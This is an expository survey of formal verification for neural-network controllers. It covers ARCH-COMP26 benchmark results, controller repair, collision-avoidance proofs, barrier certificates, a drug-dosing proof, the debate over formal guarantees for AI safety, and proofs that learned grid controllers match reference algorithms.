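Developers compare these tools every year in a friendly competition called ARCH-COMP. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which four tools worked on 12 benchmarks. In each benchmark, a feed-forward network controls a continuous-time system. The table shows how many seconds three of the tools needed for a proof.

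| Task | Period covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Unicycle model of a car | 10 s | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 1 s | unknown | 67 | 825 |
| Quadrotor | 5 s | 33 | 3,466 | unknown |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 6 s | 412 | 135 | not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 6 s | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
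| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | unknown | no result | unknown |

In the cruise control task, the car in front brakes suddenly, and the controller makes 50 decisions in the five seconds that the proof covers. Training can make a controller easier to verify. In the navigation task, CORA verified the robust controller, which was trained on sets of states instead of single points, about 180 times as fast as the standard one. Nobody verified the docking task, whose speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft, or the cart-pole task with its full set of starting states.

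These controllers are much smaller than the networks that tools can check in isolation. They have at most a thousand units, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The set of settled problems hardly changed from 2025 to 2026, although JuliaReach became faster on several of them. On the double pendulum, its time fell from 40 minutes to 14.

The timing of a controller's decisions can affect whether it meets its specification. In the single-pendulum task, the network acts every 0.05 seconds, and CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that it meets the specification. The fourth tool, immrax, models the network as acting continuously, and under that assumption the same network violates the specification.

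In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues presented CLIPPER, which applies branch-and-bound to closed loops. It connects the network and the environment over all steps in one graph and bounds the whole graph. If the bounds are too loose, it can split the range of a state at any step. In one test with the same number of splits, this made the final enclosure 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states.

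CLIPPER computed results for 10 of the 12 problem instances from ARCH-COMP 2025, which Akinwande and colleagues had converted to discrete time. It proved six of the eight specifications that hold. It took half a second for the 50 steps of cruise control, while two earlier tools based on mixed-integer programs took 12 and 111 seconds. For the 50 steps of the unicycle, it took 79 seconds, while those two tools took 3,941 and 16,348 seconds. CORA was faster on the unicycle, at 13 seconds. CLIPPER failed on the quadrotor and on spacecraft docking.

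They also tried it on an emergency braking system that uses images of the road from a simulated camera. An earlier team had divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided. CLIPPER's analysis proved 1,116 of these safe, but a simple calculation that ignores the network proves 1,105 of them safe. The controller can only brake, so if drag alone would stop the car in time, the car is safe whatever the network does. Analysing the network added 11 cells, so current methods still largely cannot verify controllers that read images.

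### Repairing a controller that fails

When a verifier fails, engineers can change the controller. Kresse and colleagues published ReachECO, a tool for this, in November 2026. It works on controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and choose one fixed action for each. These controllers are trained much like neural networks, but each is exactly equivalent to a Boolean circuit.

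ReachECO encloses the reachable states step by step until an enclosure leads to an unsafe state. It then looks for a different action in the cell concerned. If no action helps, it goes back a step and searches again, looking further ahead. A constraint solver ensures that the repairs together assign only one action to each cell. The rest of the controller stays the same.

On a cruise control task, ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers, and the repaired controllers scored better on the original training goal. In every case the enclosures stopped growing within 200 steps, which proves safety for unlimited time. Verification and repair took 19 seconds on average and changed 12.6 per cent of the cells. The time fell to two seconds when Kresse and colleagues supplied the set of states from which a crash is unavoidable, because the tool no longer had to look many steps ahead.

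In another task, a simulated car had no accidents in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier could not certify its controller. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the verifier then succeeded. The test runs had almost never visited some of these cells. Those cells may have contained real faults that testing missed, or the enclosures may have been too loose. ReachECO also certified three controllers for a version of the docking task, up to the point where the spacecraft has docked. In the controller with the most unsafe behaviour in tests, it changed 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of one per cent of the total.

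### Collision avoidance on a grid

An earlier study used a grid to check ACAS Xu, a system with networks trained to replace large tables of advice for aircraft. The ACAS Xu problems in the competition for networks in isolation cover only single pieces of advice, not whether two aircraft collide after following a long series of them.

Bak and Tran checked the closed loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). They rounded the state to a grid, so the network had only finitely many possible inputs, and worked backward from collisions to find which encounters lead to them. Rounding changes the network's inputs, so a collision on the grid may be a false alarm, but the network turned out to be unsafe without rounding too. In one encounter, it advises a weak right turn from step 60 to step 68 while the distance between the aircraft falls from 4,208 to 2,532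 feet, and it advises a strong right turn only at step 69.

ARCH-COMP includes a related system, VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend. An aircraft is descending toward another that is about 130 feet below it and 25 seconds away horizontally. The vertical distance between them must stay above 100 feet for ten steps. The advice leaves the pilot some choice of acceleration. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second is safe, even if the pilot always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together. At 22.5 feet per second, the system is safe if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but not if the pilot always picks the worst. At 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second, it fails in both cases. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA produced each of these answers in less than a quarter of a second.

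## Safety for unlimited time from invariants and certificates

Safety without a time limit is undecidable for closed loops in general, so no algorithm can find a proof for every safe loop. But many safe loops have a finite proof, which shows that some fact is true at the start, remains true after every step and rules out a crash. Checking such a proof requires examining only a single step of the loop, however long the loop runs.

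### Inductive invariants

Suppose a closed loop takes the state x to f(x) in one step. An inductive invariant is a set I that contains every starting state and contains f(x) whenever it contains x. If I contains no unsafe state, the loop is safe forever. The complete list of words equal to #pa# was a proof of this kind, because no relation leads from a word on the list to a word outside it, and #h# is not on the list.

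The set of all states that are not unsafe is usually too large to be an inductive invariant, because it includes states from which a crash is unavoidable. The braking car needs s²/10 metres to stop from speed s, which suggests the smaller set of states with p > s²/10, where p is again the distance to the wall. During full braking, p and s²/10 fall at the same rate, so the car stays in this set. If the controller lets the car coast for T seconds, the car travels sT metres at constant speed and stays in the set if

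p − sT > s²/10.

With T = 0.5, a car at 20 metres per second may coast only if it is more than 50 metres from the wall. A controller that brakes fully whenever this inequality fails keeps the car safe forever if it starts in the set.

### Barrier certificates

One can also describe an invariant by a function. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, give the conditions for systems that move continuously. Let f(x) now be the rate at which the state x changes. A differentiable function B is a barrier certificate if

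- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x,
- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x, and
- ∇B(x)·f(x) < 0 for every state x with B(x) = 0.

The last expression is the rate at which B changes as the system moves. For the system to get from a starting state to an unsafe one, B would have to rise through zero, but B is falling wherever it is zero.

For example, let x′ = 0.5x + u, where x′ is the rate of change of x. Without control, any deviation from zero grows. The controller pushes back with u = −2x, but its motor cannot push harder than 1, so u stays at −1 when x is above 0.5 and at 1 when x is below −0.5. A network with two ReLU units computes this exactly:

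u = 1 − ReLU(2x + 1) + ReLU(2x − 1).

Suppose that x starts between −1 and 1 and that the system is unsafe if x reaches 1.8 or −1.8. The function B(x) = x² − 2.25 is negative at every starting state and positive at every unsafe one. It is zero at 1.5 and −1.5. At x = 1.5, x′ = 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, so B changes at the rate 2x·x′ = −0.75. By symmetry the rate is the same at −1.5. Since B is decreasing wherever it is zero, it can never become positive, and the system stays safe forever.

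Now let x start anywhere between −2.1 and 2.1, and let the unsafe states begin at 3 and −3. The function B = x² − 4.41 fails because x′ = 0.05 at x = 2.1, so B rises there. No other function would work, since the motor is too weak above x = 2 and x grows without limit. But a failed certificate doesn't always mean that the system is unsafe. The original system is safe, yet the function x − 1.5 fails for it because it is negative at the unsafe state x = −2.

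### Finding a certificate and checking it

For systems that move in discrete steps, the corresponding conditions use three numbers γ ≤ δ < η. B must be at most γ at every initial state and at least η at every unsafe state, and whenever B(x) ≤ δ, B(f(x)) ≤ δ must also hold. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) includes a theorem that such a system is safe if and only if a certificate exists. This is consistent with undecidability. For a safe system, the function that is 0 at every state the system can reach and 1 everywhere else is always a certificate, but writing it down requires knowing which states the system can reach.

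A certificate is useful if an algorithm can check it. When the closed loop is piecewise linear or polynomial and the certificate consists of polynomial inequalities, all the conditions are decidable by Tarski's theorem. Searching for a crash and such a certificate in parallel would therefore determine whether a loop is safe whenever one of them exists. No algorithm can determine this for all of Schilling and Zimmermann's loops, so some of those loops are safe but have no such certificate. For affine programs, an algorithm can compute the strongest invariant made of polynomial equations, but even this invariant may be too weak to exclude the unsafe states.

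In practice, the search for a certificate usually fails for more ordinary reasons, such as a poor choice of function or too little time. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, calls finding one the practical crux of the method.

### Training a certificate

The function B can be a neural network. In the cycle that Abate describes, training first fits the network to the conditions on a sample of states. A solver that has the full model then searches for a state where a condition fails. For instance, it would reject x² − 4.41 with the counterexample x = 2.1. Training continues with the counterexample added to the sample. The cycle may never end, but if the solver shows that no counterexample exists, the certificate is valid regardless of how the network was trained.

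Kranzlmüller and colleagues merge the two stages. Their training computes bounds on B and its rate of change for whole sets of states instead of single points. The penalty for each condition is based on the worst value these bounds allow, so a total penalty of zero proves that every condition holds.

When the stages are separate, the solver takes most of the time. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) speeds it up for a related kind of certificate. A control barrier function B shows that every state in some region has an action that keeps the system there. In the paper's convention, B is at least zero inside the region, and every state x there must have an allowed action that keeps the rate of change of B at or above −B(x). The closer B gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never drops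 below zero.

This condition contains the product of the network's gradient and the system's motion. Vertovec and colleagues bound each factor above and below by linear functions and combine the bounds. They divide the state space into triangles, or their counterparts in higher dimensions, and split a piece across its longest edge if the bounds neither prove nor refute the condition there. The table compares the method with dReal, a general solver for nonlinear arithmetic, on a different system in each row.

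| Units in the hidden layers | Regions examined | Time | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | not available |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | not available |

Networks of the same size took under two seconds on one system and 36 minutes on another, so the number of regions can matter more than the number of units. A control barrier function proves only that safe actions exist. One still has to check that a particular learned controller chooses them, or replace its action when it doesn't.

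### Thousands of state variables

Splitting the state space becomes impractical when there are many variables. Alavi and colleagues avoid splitting for monotone systems, in which a larger state and a larger input always lead to a larger next state. In their motorway model, for example, adding cars now never reduces the number of cars later. They also assume that any state larger than an unsafe one is unsafe, as when traffic density above a limit counts as unsafe. They train B so that it never decreases when the state grows.

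Consider a box of states with lowest corner a and highest corner b. Ignoring inputs, it is enough to check that if B(a) ≤ δ, then B(f(b)) ≤ δ. Any state x in the box with B(x) ≤ δ satisfies a ≤ x, so B(a) ≤ B(x) ≤ δ. The check then gives B(f(b)) ≤ δ, and since f(x) ≤ f(b), we get B(f(x)) ≤ B(f(b)) ≤ δ. The check covers infinitely many states using only two corners, and a simulator can compute f(b) even without a known formula for f.

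With this method, Alavi and colleagues certified a motorway model with 1,000 variables in nine minutes, using 151,001 simulator queries. They certified a network of 13,659 coupled oscillators in 13 minutes, using 13,666 queries. On a population model, two earlier methods succeeded with two variables but not with three or more. If training doesn't reach a penalty of zero, the algorithm reports failure, and whether the system is safe remains unknown.

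The number of variables is less impressive than it looks, because monotone systems can be very easy to certify. Suppose a safe state z is at least as large as every starting state, and even with the largest possible input the next state after z is no larger than z. Then the states up to z form an inductive invariant, and a single query proves it. The proofs also assume that the system is monotone, which finitely many queries can refute but not establish. A car with a good brake controller may not be monotone, because if two cars have the same speed and only the closer one brakes, the closer car is soon the slower one.

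### From a control envelope to a condition on the network

Engineers have already found invariants for many kinds of machines by hand. The method VerSAILLE, which Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, introduced, reuses them. It begins with a control envelope, for which one proves a statement of this form in KeYmaera X:

start → [(control; motion)*] safe.

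This means the system is safe after any number of rounds, where each round is an action the envelope permits followed by the motion of the environment. Differential equations can describe this motion, even if they have no known closed-form solution.

The proof uses an invariant, Inv, and another tool derives a formula, Ctrl, for the actions that the envelope permits. What remains is a condition on the network u alone:

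Inv(x) → Ctrl(x, u(x)) for every state x.

For the braking car, the condition is that whenever p > s²/10, either the network brakes fully or p − sT > s²/10. This condition concerns a single pass through the network and includes neither the loop nor a time limit. Teuber and colleagues prove that if a sound verifier confirms such a condition, the closed loop containing the network is safe forever.

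The condition contains s², which ordinary network verifiers cannot handle, and it combines several cases. The Mosaic algorithm divides the inputs into regions, encloses curves between straight lines and passes the resulting linear problems to an existing verifier. A counterexample from the verifier may be a false alarm, but the network is linear in a region around it, so an exact solver can check that region with only a few variables. For piecewise-linear networks on a bounded range of inputs, Mosaic is sound and complete.

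Teuber and colleagues settled an adaptive cruise control problem in 47 to 300 seconds. A harder test was a set of networks that advise pilots to climb or descend, with one network of 270 ReLU units for each possible previous advisory. In this test, the other aircraft flies level. The networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" are safe for unlimited time, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six networks are not safe for unlimited time. In one case, a pilot told to climb is suddenly told to descend, and a near-collision follows six seconds later. Listing every region with a counterexample took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network, and there were up to 49,428 such regions.

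The two proofs don't cover the output "clear of conflict", and both networks have counterexamples when the other aircraft climbs or descends. A network that leaves its envelope may still be safe, because the envelope may exclude harmless actions.

### A drug-dosing controller

The same division of labour works outside vehicles. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) verified a network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. Every 12 hours, the network takes the concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight as inputs and outputs a dose. It has two hidden layers with 128 and 64 ReLU units.

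After a dose D, the concentration first rises and then falls. At its peak the dose contributes mD, where m is a constant that depends on how fast the patient absorbs and eliminates the drug. If the present concentration is c and the limit is L, the network must satisfy

c + m·u(c) ≤ L

for every c from 0 to L and all permitted values of the other four inputs. The condition is linear once the patient's constants are fixed, so the network verifier Marabou can check it.

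The proof assistant Rocq supplies the induction over all doses. If each dose has passed its peak before the next one is given, the drug from earlier doses can only decrease. After the new dose, it therefore contributes at most c, the concentration when that dose was given. The new dose contributes at most L − c, so the total stays within the limit L. For example, if the limit is 20 units and the present concentration is 12, the next dose may add at most 8 at its peak.

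The formal theorem limits only the drug that the controller has given, because it uses the initial concentration to choose the first dose but leaves it out of the total afterwards. This makes no difference for a patient who starts with none of the drug, and the same induction would work if the total included the initial amount. Rocq also accepts Marabou's answer as an axiom instead of checking a proof of it. The medical model is very simple. It describes a drug that patients swallow, but hospitals normally infuse vancomycin into a vein for these infections because the gut absorbs very little of it.

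The specification doesn't require the drug to cure anyone. A network that always chose a dose of zero would also satisfy it, and Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients.

### The model and the specification

Suppose it rains and the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second, it now needs 50 metres to stop. If it is 45 metres from the wall, it still satisfies p > s²/10 but will crash, even though the proof of the envelope and the check of the network are both correct.

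*Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, an August 2024 post by Andrew Dickson, makes this kind of failure its main objection to formal proofs of AI safety. A proof is about symbols, so somebody still has to write an accurate model, measure the present state of the world and make sure that the real machine matches the one in the proof. This objection has nothing to do with undecidability. Dickson gives the example of the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to rule out bugs in the lander's software. The proof did not cover the other risks, which make up about 80 per cent of the total in a Mars mission, according to one analysis that Dickson cites.

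Dickson was responding to proposals by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, and by Dalrymple and colleagues, for mathematical guarantees on machines such as DNA synthesisers. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus harms people would require simulating a human body for years, but a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell. The speaker in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares the task to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

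A comment on Dickson's post calls this partly a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested narrower guarantees, such as a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Advocates of formal proof also answer, as they do to the halting problem, that designers need only verify systems built for the purpose. For instance, a synthesiser could reject every DNA sequence that lacks a digital signature from an authority. Proving this requires a model of the synthesiser's electronics, not of the human body. Somebody still has to decide which sequences to sign, and Dickson's point about the physical machine still applies, since a manufacturing defect or a hidden switch could bypass the check. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would need continuous physical inspections.

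The same approach works for the car in the rain. Engineers can prove safety for every maximum deceleration between 4 and 5 with the invariant p > s²/8. At 20 metres per second, the car must then stay more than 50 metres from the wall, instead of more than 40 metres. The proof covers a wet road but not an icy one, and each extension of the model makes the controller more cautious.

Invariants can guarantee safety for unlimited time. In his post, Dickson expects guarantees about approximate models at best, and only over short periods, but that time limit is too strict. For example, the energy of a frictionless pendulum stays constant, which limits its swing forever, and proving this requires no simulation. A proof of this kind about a real pendulum or a real car can fail because the model is wrong, but not because the period is too long.

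The specification may be harder to get right than the model. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that there are fundamental limits to specifying correct behaviour, and reports that even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete. The complexity result alone is not a strong objection, since checking ReLU networks is just as hard and tools settle most of the competition's problems. A more serious problem is that some requirements have no adequate formula. "Never run both motors in opposite directions" is easy to write as a formula, but "never harm another computer on the internet" is not, because a series of innocent requests might trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's server.

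Even good rules can fail if someone looks for gaps in them. Bridges built to engineering rules rarely collapse, and a computer could check that a design follows those rules. But the rules were written for engineers who want the bridge to stand. A system that searched for a design that follows every rule but still collapses might well find one.

Dickson accepted that AI would help with finding proofs but saw little evidence that it would soon help with models. AI systems have since become much better at proofs, including the proof of Novikov's theorem. This progress should make certificates easier to find. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* also welcomes the use of AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety. The dispute is mainly about whether proofs can protect against the most powerful AI systems. Dickson expects formal verification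 of cars and drones to save lives by checking the approximate models they rely on.

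## A learned controller proved equal to its specification

An invariant can prove that a loop stays safe forever. A similar argument can prove that a learned controller and a trusted reference behave the same way on inputs of every length, even if the environment gives them unlimited memory. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, gave such proofs for arithmetic and for a controller that can run any program. They also proved that no general testing method could have given the same guarantee.

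### Learning from visible traces

The environment is an unlimited grid of cells, each blank or holding one symbol. At each step the controller reads the symbol in its current cell, writes a symbol there, and moves to a neighbouring cell or stops. The grid serves as memory, like a Turing machine's tape, so a controller with finitely many states can run any program.

For each task, Papazov and colleagues wrote a reference controller by hand, which they call the expert. The learned controller is trained on traces of the expert's runs. A trace lists what the expert read, what it wrote and where it moved at each step, but not which state it was in.

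In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that no algorithm can learn every computable function from examples of inputs and outputs alone, however many it sees. Papazov and Flammarion proved in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025) that traces of the computation's steps are enough, because a learner that goes through all possible controllers makes only finitely many mistakes before it finds a correct one. But no algorithm can compute in advance, for every function, a set of traces that is certain to be enough.

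The main type of network stores its memory as a list of numbers, h. When it reads the symbol x, it replaces h with Aₓh, where Aₓ is the matrix for that symbol. Two more matrices turn the old h into a score for each symbol the network could write and each move it could make, and the network picks the symbol and move with the highest scores. Its memory is therefore a switched linear system in which the symbol it reads determines the matrix. Training adjusts the matrices so that the expert's choices score close to 1 and all others close to 0.

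| Task | Parameters | Training traces | Longest training input | Longest test input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 891 | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Decimal addition | 8,227 | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 5,280 | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |
| Decimal multiplication | 162,108 | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |
| Universal interpreter | 4,335 | 75 | 5 symbols | 500 symbols |

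For arithmetic, the length is the number of digits in each of the two numbers. A network passes a test only if every action matches the expert's, and adding two 5,000-digit numbers made up only of ones takes 50,070,010 actions.

The universal interpreter runs other programs, which are given to it as Turing machines. The grid holds a machine's table and, below it, the tape with the machine's input. The controller looks up the row for the machine's present state and symbol, carries out the instruction and repeats. It uses three movable bookmarks to jump between the table and the tape. The controller was trained on traces from only five machines, but it also ran five new ones without a mistake, including one that reverses a string and one that copies it.

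The table shows the best networks, and many others failed. For binary addition, Papazov and colleagues trained nine networks on different schedules. All nine passed the tests with random 5,000-digit numbers, but four failed on numbers that repeat a single digit.

### No computable test length

For any two controllers, there is a length L such that if they agree on all inputs up to length L, they agree on all longer ones too. This is because they either agree everywhere or differ on some input of finite length. But no algorithm can compute a suitable L from the descriptions of the two controllers (Lemma 4.1 of the paper), so there is no general way to calculate how long the tests have to be.

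The proof starts from the halting problem. Given a Turing machine M and its input, we can build two controllers that each simulate M for as many steps as their own input has symbols. They perform the same visible actions during the simulation. Their last actions differ if M has halted by the end of it and are the same otherwise. Both controllers stop on every input, and they agree on all inputs exactly when M never halts. Suppose we could compute a length L such that any disagreement between the two controllers shows up on some input of up to L symbols. We could then run both on all those inputs and find out whether M ever halts, which no algorithm can do for every M.

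The lemma is a special case of a result that Chen, Ma and Li (2025) proved in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*. For any class of yes-or-no functions on strings that a computer can evaluate, a computable test length exists if and only if equivalence is decidable. If we can compute the length, we can decide equivalence by testing every input up to that length. Conversely, if we can decide equivalence, we can list all pairs of descriptions up to a given size, discard the equivalent pairs, and find the shortest input on which each remaining pair differs. The longest of these inputs gives the test length. For finite automata with at most n states, inputs of up to 2n − 2 letters are enough. By the same principle, Yang and colleagues conclude that no algorithm that always stops can learn every two-layer transformer perfectly from examples and a limit on the transformer's size.

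The test length for finite automata doesn't apply to the controllers on the grid, even though they have finitely many states. It would apply if the controllers had to agree on every sequence of symbols, but many sequences never occur on the grid, because a controller's own writing and moving determine what it reads next. For example, if the first symbol is a blank, the expert for binary addition stops, while one of the learned controllers moves left. This difference doesn't matter, because the first cell always contains a digit. To ignore such differences, a verifier has to know which sequences can occur on the grid, and this is undecidable in general.

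### Wrong controllers that match every training trace

Short tests can mislead people even about something as simple as addition. The lemma leaves this possibility open, and Papazov and colleagues confirm it by constructing a wrong controller with 14 states.

The expert for binary addition has 11 states. It begins by moving right across the first number in a single state until it reaches the plus sign. The wrong controller replaces this state with four states that count the digits. It continues exactly like the expert if it reaches the plus sign after at most three digits, but halts if it finds a fourth. On 1111 + 1, both controllers write a 1 at the fourth step, but the expert moves right and the wrong controller halts, leaving the sum unsolved.

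The two controllers produce identical traces on all 196 pairs of binary numbers with at most three digits, counting leading zeros, so even a complete set of training traces could not distinguish them. A similar controller for multiplication has 38 states, six more than its expert. It matches every trace for numbers of up to five digits but stops at the sixth digit of the first number.

Longer tests rule out only smaller counters. A controller with 5,011 states could count to 5,000 in the same way and pass every test in the table for binary addition. The network's size doesn't rule this out, because its memory holds 11 numbers of 32 bits each and so has up to 2³⁵² states.

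Training seems to avoid such solutions. In one experiment, the networks for binary addition were large enough to represent the 14-state controller, yet five of six passed the tests with 5,000 digits. Papazov and colleagues take this as evidence that training favours rules that work at any length, but they leave open why.

### Extracting a finite controller

A network with fixed precision is already a finite-state machine, but it has far too many states to inspect, so the first step of the proof is to extract a smaller machine from it. Researchers have done this with recurrent networks for decades, as *Logic-Gated Time-Shared Feedforward Networks for Alternating Finite Automata* (2026) recounts. In the simplest method, which *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) uses, every value of the network's memory becomes a state. If two input sequences lead to the same value, the network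 responds identically to the same later inputs.

Papazov and colleagues use two methods. The first runs the network on sample inputs and records its memory h after every step. It links any two recorded values at most ε apart and turns each linked group into a state. If one state and one symbol lead to several states, it merges those states. If a state would have to perform two different actions on the same symbol, the groups are too coarse, so the method halves ε and starts again. For binary addition, 100 sample inputs and ε = 0.5 gave 23 states, and merging states with identical behaviour left 22.

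The second method needs a variant of the network in which every column of every matrix is a list of probabilities. After normal training, the method adds a penalty of 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …) for each column. The penalty is 0.5 for the probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, 0.18 for 0.9 and 0.1, and 0 when one probability is 1. The weight of the penalty rises during 5,000 further training steps, until each column has one entry close to 1. Choosing the largest entry in each column then gives a finite controller. This variant of the network failed to learn even the training traces for decimal arithmetic, so the method produced controllers only for the other three tasks.

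### Matching states with phases

An extracted controller usually has more states than the expert, and its states are numbered differently, so one cannot compare the two tables directly. The proof instead relates both controllers to the phases of the expert's algorithm.

The expert for binary addition takes the digits of the second number one at a time, starting from the right, and adds them to the first number. A marker in the row below shows which column comes next. For 11 + 10, the expert first removes the 0, which leaves 11 + 1. It then removes the 1 and adds it in the second column from the right, which turns 11 into 101. At the start of every round, the number on the left equals the original first number plus the digits removed so far, each at its original place value. The number on the left is therefore the correct sum when no digits remain.

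The proof divides this algorithm into 27 phases. For each phase it lists the expert's state, the possible states of the extracted controller, and the symbols that either controller could read. In the phase "add one above the marker", for instance, the expert is in state 5 and the 22-state controller is in state 10. If the cell contains a 0, both write 1 and move down. If it contains a 1, both write 0 and move left to carry. Either way, both then enter states that the proof lists for the next phase. They can't read a blank or a plus sign, because the cell above the marker always contains a digit at this point.

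Fifty such checks cover every phase. Both controllers start in matching states on the same grid, and each step keeps their grids, positions and phases the same. By induction, they produce the same trace and stop at the same time, however long the numbers are. The matching pairs of configurations form an inductive invariant for the two controllers together.

Papazov and colleagues give eight proofs of this kind.

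| Task | Extraction method | States of the expert | States extracted | Phases | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | distance | 11 | 22 | 27 | 50 |
| Binary addition | penalty | 11 | 17 | 27 | 52 |
| Binary multiplication | distance | 32 | 61 | 67 | 130 |
| Binary multiplication | penalty | 32 | 52 | 94 | 201 |
| Decimal addition | distance | 19 | 52 | 59 | 266 |
| Decimal multiplication | distance | 108 | 182 | 207 | 1,509 |
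| Universal interpreter | distance | 15 | 44 | 92 | 160 |
| Universal interpreter | penalty | 15 | 28 | 91 | 162 |

The last two proofs cover every correctly encoded Turing machine with a binary input, although the training traces came from only five machines. If the simulated machine never halts, the two controllers agree at every step. The proof for the 44-state controller excludes empty inputs because that controller has no rule for a blank in the first cell. The 28-state controller has such a rule, so its proof includes empty inputs.

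The AI model GPT-6 Astra wrote all eight proofs, and Papazov and colleagues verified them. A program checks the entries in the tables of phases and states, but not the arguments about which symbols can appear on inputs of any length, so the result depends on human readers to check those arguments.

*Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025), a workshop version of the study, noted that equivalence is undecidable for Turing machines. It concluded that no general procedure could compare its networks with the experts, and so it relied on random tests. That conclusion is correct, but particular controllers can still be proved equivalent to their experts, and a year later the same researchers had eight such proofs.

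All eight proofs depend on an expert whose algorithm people already understand, and anyone who has an expert that adds numbers doesn't need a network to do it. There may be no hundred-state expert to compare with a controller that drives a car. The car's sensors also supply numbers instead of a handful of symbols, though *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) describes an extraction method for such inputs.

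### From the extracted controller back to the network

The eight proofs are about the extracted controllers. To apply them to the networks, Papazov and colleagues need a further assumption for each of the two extraction methods, and they have only empirical support for these assumptions.

The first method depends on the assumption that the extracted graph of states and transitions is stable, meaning that no further run of the network would change it. For binary addition, the graph stayed the same from the fourth of 100 sample inputs onward, and for the universal interpreter, from the 23rd of 100. For decimal multiplication, it was still changing shortly before the 1,870th of 2,000 inputs. No finite sample can prove stability. For example, a network's score for stopping could rise by a tiny amount at every step and exceed the other scores only after a billion steps. The method would group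 the slightly different memory values into one state and miss the change.

The assumption for the second method is more specific. If the network followed the extracted controller perfectly, its memory would always have a 1 in the position of the current state and 0 everywhere else. In practice some of the probability leaks to other positions. Let ε now be an upper limit on the leakage, measured as the sum of the differences in all positions. Let μ be the smallest lead that a correct action has over any other action when there is no leakage, and let ρ be the largest rounding error in a score. The network always chooses the correct action if

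μ > ε + 2ρ.

Since the matrix entries all lie between 0 and 1, leakage can reduce the lead by at most ε. Rounding can lower the correct score by ρ and raise a competing score by ρ. For example, suppose the correct action scores 0.95 and a competing action scores 0.05, so μ is 0.9. If the memory is (0.9, 0.1) instead of (1, 0), ε is 0.2 and the lead is at least 0.7 before rounding.

One can compute μ from the weights, and after training with the penalty it is very close to 1. ε is harder to establish because it has to hold for all inputs and at every step. In the universal interpreter, the largest probability in each column is above 1 − 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so each step may leak up to about a four-millionth of the total probability from the correct position. If the leaks added up, nothing might be left there after about four million steps, and copying a string of 500 symbols takes over 15 million.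 The leakage may well stay small, because steps that lead from several states to the same one bring the leaked probability back, but nobody has proved this for these networks.

Engineers can avoid both assumptions by using the extracted controller instead of the network. They can also turn that controller back into a network of the first type whose weights are all 0 or 1. Papazov and colleagues prove that such a network follows its finite controller exactly, at any numerical precision.

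### One controller and every program

The universal interpreter's weights are fixed, and only the program and its input on the grid change. The group in Novikov and Boone's theorem is also fixed, and only the word w changes. If the program searches for a derivation of w = 1 in that group and halts when it finds one, the extracted 28-state controller stops exactly when w is the identity. No algorithm can therefore decide for every w whether this one controller will stop.

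We know this controller's complete table and have a proof that it always acts like the expert. The proof shows that the two either both stop or both run forever, but not which. Other specifications are undecidable for the same reason, for instance that the controller never writes a 1 in a certain cell.

The proof of equality can still be useful for a particular program. For example, one can prove that the program that copies a string halts on every input by studying its ten states. Because the extracted controller simulates every program correctly, it also halts whenever it runs this one, however long the string is.
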